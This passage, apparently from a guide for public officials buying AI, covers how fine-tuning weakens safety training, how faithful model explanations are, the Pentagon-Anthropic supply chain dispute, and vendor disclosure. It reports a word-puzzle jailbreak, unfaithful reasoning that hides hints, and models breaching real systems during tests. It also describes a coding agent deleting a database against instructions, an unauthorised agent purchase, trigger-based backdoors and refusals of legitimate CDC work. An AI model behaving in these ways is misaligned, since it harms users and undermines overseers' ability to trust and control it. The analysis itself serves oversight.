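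### Safety training as a removable filter

Some safety measures are filters, which an engineer can remove without changing the model's weights. Safety training, however, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind they preferred more likely.

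Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about politically sensitive subjects, but some of the censorship is in the weights. Outside groups have reduced this censorship by fine-tuning the model again or editing its weights, and they report that the model kept most of its other abilities. So people can remove trained behaviour from a model, but the result is a different model that needs its own tests.

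Anthropic researchers used a word puzzle to trick Claude into spelling out "bomb" and starting to give instructions. Features that promote grammatical, consistent text then kept the sentence going, even though features that promote refusal were already active. Claude refused only when it reached the start of a new sentence. The tendency to refuse was competing with other tendencies in the same set of weights, whereas a filter would have either blocked the text or let it through.

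This matters for approvals because vendors often fine-tune a general model for a particular trade, which can unintentionally weaken its safety training. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, to make a clinical assistant, lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. Its score on medical exam questions barely moved, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, so a hospital that checked only that score would have seen little sign of a problem. Attempts to repair the model can also make it worse. In a separate run, a crude full-strength correction to the weights cut the refusal rate to 13.5 per cent and the medical score to 20.7 per cent.

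The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies a great deal. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of a Llama model, gave unsafe responses 61.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original. Another medical version of the same Llama model did so only 4.8 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found, on its own test, that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it started from, while three other medical models were less safe. A fine-tuned model can look safer on one test and far more dangerous on another, so a buyer needs results from a test that resembles the intended use.

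Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. Few vendors would train a benefits assistant on deliberately insecure code, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often this happens by accident. But it does show that a developer can't assume fine-tuning on a narrow task will affect only that task.

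The filter belief leads an official to approve a customised model based on the original's safety record. The opposite assumption, that any customisation makes a model dangerous, could lead an official to reject one needlessly, since some of the medical models were about as safe as the originals or safer. The remedy for both mistakes is to test the version the county will use.

### The explanation as a record

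If an official asks the county's assistant why it told a resident that her benefits would stop, it will give a reason. To do so, the model runs again on text that now includes its earlier answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this second computation uses whatever produced the first answer, and that it could build a plausible story from the answer alone. Anthropic saw something similar when Claude did simple addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude combined one path that estimated the total with another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

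Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, though it ought to be better evidence than a reason given afterwards. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models, all with public weights, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question normally, and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with a range from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best.

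Models acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a professor's supposed opinion only 53.9 per cent of the time. The second figure is more worrying for a benefits office, because a caseworker's opinion in the case notes might sway a draft letter without appearing among its reasons. The study did not test this.

Residents and officials often see only the final answer, which was less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero.

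These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate in the present study was 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the difference partly to its more explicit hints, so it would be wrong to read it as a year's progress.

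There is also good evidence that models' explanations have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The score was the gain in accuracy from the explanation, divided by the largest gain possible. For example, if predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 76 per cent with it, the score is 6 divided by 30, or 20 per cent.

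Scores ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

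Buying a larger model may not make its explanations more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Young found no strong relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. The three studies used different tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research that found faithfulness also depends on the task. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model may also keep writing reasoning long after its answer is settled.

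An official who mistakes a model's explanations for records of how it reached its decisions will accept them as an audit trail, and may approve a system for eligibility or hiring because it "shows its reasons". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can even change the decision. If the vendor keeps records of the passages the search retrieved, the figures entered into the benefits calculator, and the calculator's result, the county can audit those instead.

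Officials shouldn't dismiss a model's stated reasons, because some of them are easy to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidate answers, such as films, and explain what was missing from one they rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the text. Larger models may do better. If the reason given in a letter is that a resident sent no proof of income, a caseworker can check the file, however the model actually reached its decision.

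### "Only autocomplete", and the model as a person

Officials who have learned to distrust fluent text can mistakenly dismiss a model as autocomplete. A model that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. Anthropic's researchers expected to show that Claude wrote rhyming verse without planning, but found that it picked a rhyming word before starting the line. When they suppressed the word it had picked, "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

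Slogans about what language models do are even less accurate when the models can use tools. Lin cites a system that connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Another system, which searches and reads scientific papers, reached 85.2 per cent precision on questions about the literature. Experts with PhD-level training scored 73.8 per cent, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. These results are from 2024, and models have improved a good deal since. In April 2026, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science still described AI as unable to replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin would have them ask which tasks they mean and how reliably a particular system does them.

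An official who believes the model is just autocomplete may reject the system because they expect nothing useful from it. The same belief can also lead to careless approval, because an official who thinks the assistant "only writes text" may not ask what that text can set off through the system's tools, such as a change to a resident's file. Rabanser and colleagues mention an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

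Treating the model as a person is the opposite error, and the way people describe AI encourages it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Describing the AI as able to feel did more than describing it as autonomous to make participants attribute a mind to it and give moral weight to AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Neither description consistently affected which policies people supported. The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, so this is weak evidence about how an official would decide on a real product.

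The clearer danger is that officials will hold the software responsible for decisions that people made. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An official who thinks of the assistant as a disobedient employee is likely to demand a better-behaved one. But someone had given the software permission to delete the database and relied on a written instruction to prevent it. The county makes the equivalent decision when it chooses whether the benefits assistant may write to case files or only read them.

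## Common mistakes about where a system runs and who controls it

An official can understand a model well and still be wrong about whose computers run it, who can change it and who may forbid a use. Product names rarely settle these questions, because one name can refer to different setups. "DeepSeek" can mean a phone app that sends text to China, or a file of model weights on a laptop with no internet connection. "Claude" can mean a commercial service with the developer's filters, or a copy on a military network that the developer can't access.

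### An app and a file of weights

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both through a free chatbot app and as downloadable weights. Within weeks, governments began to ban DeepSeek from official devices.

When someone types a question into the DeepSeek app, the question goes to DeepSeek's servers. The company states in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China, where the state can compel companies to hand data over. If an agency downloads the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and runs them on its own computer, DeepSeek receives nothing. The weights can't send data themselves, but the software that runs them could, so a careful IT department would still monitor that computer's network traffic. American cloud companies also host copies of R1, and an agency that uses one of these copies sends its text to the cloud company instead of DeepSeek.

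The bans differ in whether they cover downloaded weights as well as DeepSeek's own services. Virginia's Executive Order 46, of February 2025, forbids state employees to download or use the DeepSeek "application" on government devices. Read literally, that does not stop a state laboratory from running the weights on its own server. Australia's direction to federal agencies, issued the same month, covers DeepSeek "products, applications and web services". Downloaded weights are arguably a product, so an Australian agency that wanted to study R1 on an isolated machine would need advice on whether the direction covers them. The Czech cyber security agency's warning of July 2025 covers DeepSeek's products and web services, but explicitly exempts the company's open models where an organisation runs them locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

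The Czech wording most closely matches where the data goes, but a broader ban isn't necessarily a mistake. A local copy keeps whatever DeepSeek trained into the weights, including some political censorship, and a ministry may doubt that its staff would install the model properly. Officials are mistaken if they ban a local copy because the app stores data in China, or approve one as harmless because no data leaves the building.

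### What a security certificate covers

The US government approves cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Assessors check a service's security controls, such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how its staff respond to a break-in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and clearance for two of the Pentagon's security levels, the highest available for unclassified information. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

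A facility clearance covers whether a company is fit to handle secrets. Like the county's own security review, these approvals don't measure how often a system gives wrong answers or which requests it refuses. Officials can easily forget this when they use a certificate in place of the whole assessment.

The district court used these approvals more narrowly, as evidence that the Pentagon had not regarded Anthropic's restrictions on Claude as a security risk before 2026. That inference about officials' views is reasonable, but the approvals would not have justified conclusions about how Claude would behave, especially a version that Anthropic had not yet trained.

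### An environment that someone described as sealed

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions called the setting a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

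The models' behavior was therefore partly at fault, but a description of their environment could not have contained them. Whether software can reach the outside world depends on network settings and login details. If the vendor tells the county that a pilot of the benefits assistant runs in a "test environment", the county's IT staff can check by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine and to open a live case file with the assistant's test account. If either attempt succeeds, the environment isn't sealed, even if the vendor describes it as a test environment.

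### How the Pentagon came to exclude Claude

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, it also relied partly on a claim about who could access a machine. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its reasons in court.

According to the district court, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

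In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind.

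Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

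The written reasons came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, completed on 2 March. Michael had been negotiating with Amodei for months. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The district court found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He warned that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, which he called drift. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that the vendor could make an unapproved change that would be hard to detect. He said the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic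 insisted on limits beyond the law, asked for a role in approving operations, criticised the department in the press, and questioned how the military had used Claude.

This argument combines three questions that an approver has to consider separately: whether the vendor can interfere with a copy that is already running, what the vendor can train into the next version, and which uses the vendor's contract forbids. A vendor may have no access to a running copy and still control the next version completely. It may also forbid a use in its contract but have no technical means of preventing it.

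### Who can reach a running copy

Anthropic answered the memo with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who stated that the company's role in putting Claude on the Pentagon's systems ends once it has provided the model. After that, Anthropic can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model doesn't drift while it runs. Anthropic also can't update Claude the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test that model before anyone approves it for use.

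Anthropic could interfere during an operation only if it had a way into the system, such as a remote login or a program that reports back to the company. The district court found no description of any such access in the government's record, even in general terms.

The government's position then changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still considered it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued that the department was worried that Anthropic might poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

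The declarations came from a company with billions of dollars at stake, and the judge decided the case on written evidence, without a trial. Even so, they are persuasive on this point because the Pentagon could have contradicted them. Its own staff and contractors ran the systems, and it had begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. It offered no evidence of access and did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

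The finding applies to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, not to Claude in general. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene as it happens. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Michael's account of a vendor that could step in mid-task would have been more accurate for a hosted commercial service, which is the kind the county would probably buy.

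The government's lawyers also relied on a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

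The episode suggests that a vendor's general-purpose restrictions can stop a public agency from doing legitimate work. It is poor evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a military copy of its model, or that Claude Gov would refuse the same prompts. The district court did not say whether the refusals came from the model's weights or from a separate safeguard, which the vendor could switch off for one customer without changing the model.

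### Who shapes the next version

The Pentagon's stronger argument is that Anthropic influences each version of Claude by training it before the Pentagon receives it. That influence does not require a backdoor, and it would not be reduced even if everything in the declarations about access after delivery were true.

On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion of Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-to-one majority that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk. It was important to the court that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model to block tasks it doesn't want Claude to do, as the company admitted, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

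Katsas also described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A department that disagrees with Anthropic about surveillance or weapons therefore has some reason to wonder what the next version will be reluctant to do, even if it doesn't suspect sabotage. Anthropic could openly and in good faith train Claude to be reluctant to do certain things, and officials might still discover the full extent of that reluctance only when Claude refused an order.

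Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had already raised this kind of worry when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The Pentagon could keep the version of Claude it has already tested, but models have improved so quickly that a military that froze its software in early 2026 would soon have a much weaker tool than its rivals. In practice, a department that depends on Claude has to accept new versions from a company it may not trust.

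The district court had considered the risk from new versions a month earlier and was not persuaded. The Pentagon decides when a new version goes into use, and it first tests each one with prompts that imitate the intended tasks. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The government produced no evidence that the tests would miss a planted flaw. Because the Pentagon could decline a future version, the court saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

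Good test results should make an official more confident in a new version of a model, but they can't rule out deliberate sabotage by the company that trained it. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular date or phrase, and the model would pass every test that left out the trigger. Anthropic researchers built models like that as an experiment in 2024.

The district court's other reply is harder to answer. Every AI developer trains its own models, and many suppliers of defence software could add an unwanted function in an update. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model gives that power to a different company. If the technology is no riskier than the alternatives, the case for excluding Anthropic depends on whether the company is less trustworthy than the others, and knowing how neural networks work won't settle that.

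### Who may forbid a use

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was a contract term. The district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a commander had broken the rule, the software would not have reported it to Anthropic.

Michael nevertheless wrote that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the company had asked for an approval role in the chain of decisions. He later explained the second claim by saying that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

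Michael's other example was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Michael took it as questioning whether Claude should have been used in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and before the ban Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude being used in the operation.

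The D.C. Circuit gave this incident much more weight. According to the majority, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

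A contract term can affect an operation without any technical enforcement, because officers and contractors who take contracts seriously will hesitate, and a general can't plan around a phone call to a vendor who may refuse. But the uncertainty comes from the wording of an agreement, and the usual remedies are to negotiate clearer wording or buy from someone else. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. The government replied that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. The district court noted that Michael had not raised this in his memo, and that existing rules already restrict the use of subcontractors the government has barred.

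The government's lawyers also narrowed the ban in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the district court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. Contractors could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to. This position is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would plant malicious functions in its model, since a model with hidden flaws could also write flawed code. It fits better with a wish to stop depending on Anthropic as a supplier.

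### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it won one and lost the other.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
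| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Was Anthropic or Claude a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
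| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no notice before the ban | Yes, it had prompt notice and then a chance to contest the ban |

The wording explains part of the difference. The district court read the older law as aimed at covert acts and hacking by hostile parties, and decided that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or publicly insisting on contract terms. A law that covers manipulation by "any person" could more easily apply to a domestic company with no hostile intent. One could argue that a vendor manipulates how its product operates by training a model to refuse certain tasks, but that argument would apply to almost any AI developer that trains its models to refuse anything.

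Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The two courts disagreed on free speech and fair process even though they were considering largely the same events, so the wording of the laws can't fully explain their disagreement.

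Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. At the May hearing, she had criticized Hegseth's decision as strongly as her two colleagues criticized Anthropic's case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

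On 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The D.C. Circuit doesn't hear appeals from the California court, so both rulings stand for now. Anthropic is not a supply chain risk under one law, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude as a risk under the other.

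### Whether the stated risk was the real reason

The district court found the memo wrong. It also concluded that the security risk was a pretext and that the government wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised it.

The timing was one reason. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo was ready on the Monday, and the formal decision followed on the Tuesday. The record contained no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk from before that weekend, despite about two years of work together. On the Wednesday, two days after calling the company hostile and an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

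Other official acts were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with cybersecurity uses. And when he announced the ban, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", neither of which concerns how a model works.

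The procedure was irregular too. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract, provided it instead. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures the department had considered and why they would not work. In his letters, Hegseth asserted that none were reasonably available but did not discuss any.

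An American court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The district court found that the designation had both flaws. The government also hurt its case by shifting its argument from mid-operation sabotage to poisoned updates, because judges are supposed to review the reasons an agency actually had, and the government's reasons seemed to change whenever someone challenged them. However, Michael had mentioned vendor changes in his original memo, so the government's lawyers did not invent that concern later.

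The government argued that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. It also argued that it would have been unlikely to keep negotiating if its real complaint had been about speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the government excluded Anthropic because the company refused the term. But in the California case, the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the rights the contract gave the department. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, which makes it less clear why refusing to sign would have created it.

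The finding of pretext complicates the case as evidence of how officials judge AI. The district court said the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". But if Hegseth decided on the ban for other reasons, the misunderstanding didn't cause it, and a better explanation of Claude's architecture would not have prevented it.

The officials may not have misunderstood. Michael ran the Pentagon's research and engineering office and cited its expertise in his declaration. The department had itself tested Claude, and whoever installed it presumably knew who could log in. The court records don't show whether Michael was picturing the commercial service, describing the worst case he could imagine without checking whether it was possible, or choosing his words to fit a law about sabotage.

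Anthropic did not see the memo until after it had sued. If the department had sent it on 2 March, the company could have disputed the claim about mid-operation shutdowns before Hegseth signed anything, and the department could have checked the answer with its own engineers. Hegseth might well have gone ahead with the ban anyway, but he would have had to justify it by the contract terms and the risk in future versions, where the Pentagon's case was stronger.

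## What vendors' documents and demonstrations tell a buyer

The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. Most public bodies have no team that could do the same, so their officials learn about a product largely from the vendor's proposal, questionnaire answers and live demonstration. They can usually learn from these what the product is for, but not how often it goes wrong.

### Requirements and scorecards

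*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven American cities buy AI. It draws on the same 19 interviews as Eslami and colleagues, held between December 2023 and June 2024, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

A formal purchase begins with a request for proposals, in which the buyer describes its needs and invites vendors to bid. Vendors may already have shaped that request. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023), Autio, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022, with funding from Google Cloud. They heard that public servants often list features copied from vendors' descriptions without defining the problem they want to solve. Eight of the 11 officials said a poor fit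 between product and problem was one of the biggest difficulties in buying AI. If the county copies its requirements from one company's brochure for a benefits assistant, that company will score well even if the assistant's letters are often wrong.

City employees then score the bids. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues the scoring screen from a past IT purchase. Ten employees had each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications. They met to discuss the scores and chose three vendors to give live demonstrations.

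A buyer has good reason to check who is behind a product. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faces fraud charges. Ten scorers also limit the influence of any one person's enthusiasm, but they don't help much if none of them knows that a chatbot can invent a rule.

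IT staff add their own criteria, such as security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. These criteria suit conventional software, which reviewers often assume does what its programmers specified. Johnson and colleagues found that reviewers did not typically ask whether an AI system works as the vendor claims, or whether the data it will process in use resembles the data it was trained on. When one city bought a chatbot, its staff never considered that it might make up answers, and accuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Schools' reviews seem to have a similar gap. Sequeira reports that a vendor must usually sign a data agreement, complete a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews.

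Some cities knew what to ask vendors but could not interpret the answers. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, but did not know what value would be acceptable. Vendors also tested their products on their own private data, so a buyer could not fairly compare two bidders' figures.

Other vendors refused to answer, often citing intellectual property. They withheld accuracy figures by demographic group, and some would not say whether they would train models on the city's data. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she turned the product down, as her city's policy allowed. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Some vendors were more open. One told the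 city where its autonomous drones performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep them out of those settings.

### What vendors write when governments ask

San José's privacy staff had the same trouble getting answers. When they found that other governments did too, they proposed working together, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The resulting GovAI Coalition published a standard questionnaire for vendors in March 2024.

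The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* contains good questions. A vendor has to describe the data it used for training and testing, the system's current performance, the conditions in which the system does badly and the errors it can make. The vendor also has to say whether customers can stay on the current model when an update arrives, which the county would want to know before the vendor replaces the model that writes the county's letters.

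*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors wrote in 39 completed FactSheets, each with answers to 23 open-ended questions. It also draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets independently on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, and 3 means specific detail. The examples below paraphrase real answers.

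| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We collected our own data, legally and with proprietary methods | Our internal tests and customers' feedback show high accuracy |
| 2 | We train on web pages that our government customers have published | Our precision is 79.5 per cent and our target is 90 per cent |
| 3 | We use a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed | No vendor scored 3 |

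On training data, 22 of the 39 sheets received the lowest score and 10 received a 2. On performance, 21 sheets contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and the limits of its use, with 16 of the 39 sheets scoring 3.

The scale measures how much a vendor disclosed, so a sheet with a low score could describe an excellent product. Kuehnert and colleagues also did not check whether the vendors' answers were true. The vendor that reported 79.5 per cent precision had told buyers that about one in five of its system's answers was wrong on its own test. A buyer may well prefer a sheet that promises "high accuracy", so the more candid vendor can lose the sale.

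The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, which gives vendors a reason to treat them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Others wrote that their products would "revolutionize government operations" or give "tireless" support. When asked about performance, one vendor said its product cut the time to write a report by 70 to 90 per cent. A budget officer would find that useful, but would also need to know how many of the reports were wrong.

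Some buyers wanted a sales document. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve the problem. Others wanted evidence that a system was safe and suitable for their own residents. A vendor writing one public document for both groups will probably favour the first, because it is easier to satisfy.

### Why vendors say little

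Vendors said they kept their answers short partly because public records laws let anyone request documents that a company sends to a government, so a detailed answer could reach a competitor. Small firms without legal departments worried about this most. Vendors regarded their prompts, internal rules of thumb and fine-tuning methods as their main advantage over rivals. This may explain why they don't disclose their methods, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out test results, since an error rate reveals little about how a product works.

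Many vendors also lacked the information. A company that builds its product on a model such as GPT-4 can't describe training data that the model's developer has never disclosed to it. The county's vendor would be in this position, but it could still test the finished assistant on benefits questions, so not knowing how the developer trained the model is no reason to leave the performance answer blank.

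A fuller sheet can also be hard to use. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* includes a sample sheet from a fictitious company whose program recognises sounds. The company says that it has not evaluated one likely bias and that the program can misclassify noisy recordings. It also reports a mean average precision of 0.357 and an area under the curve of 0.968, where 1 is perfect on both measures.

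Both figures can be accurate. The area under the curve is the chance that the program ranks a clip containing a given sound, such as a siren, above a clip without it. Average precision depends on how many of the clips the program ranks highest contain a siren, and it can be low when sirens are rare. A vendor reporting only one figure would be tempted to choose 0.968, and few purchasing officers would think to ask for the other.

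### The case for the FactSheet as a conversation starter

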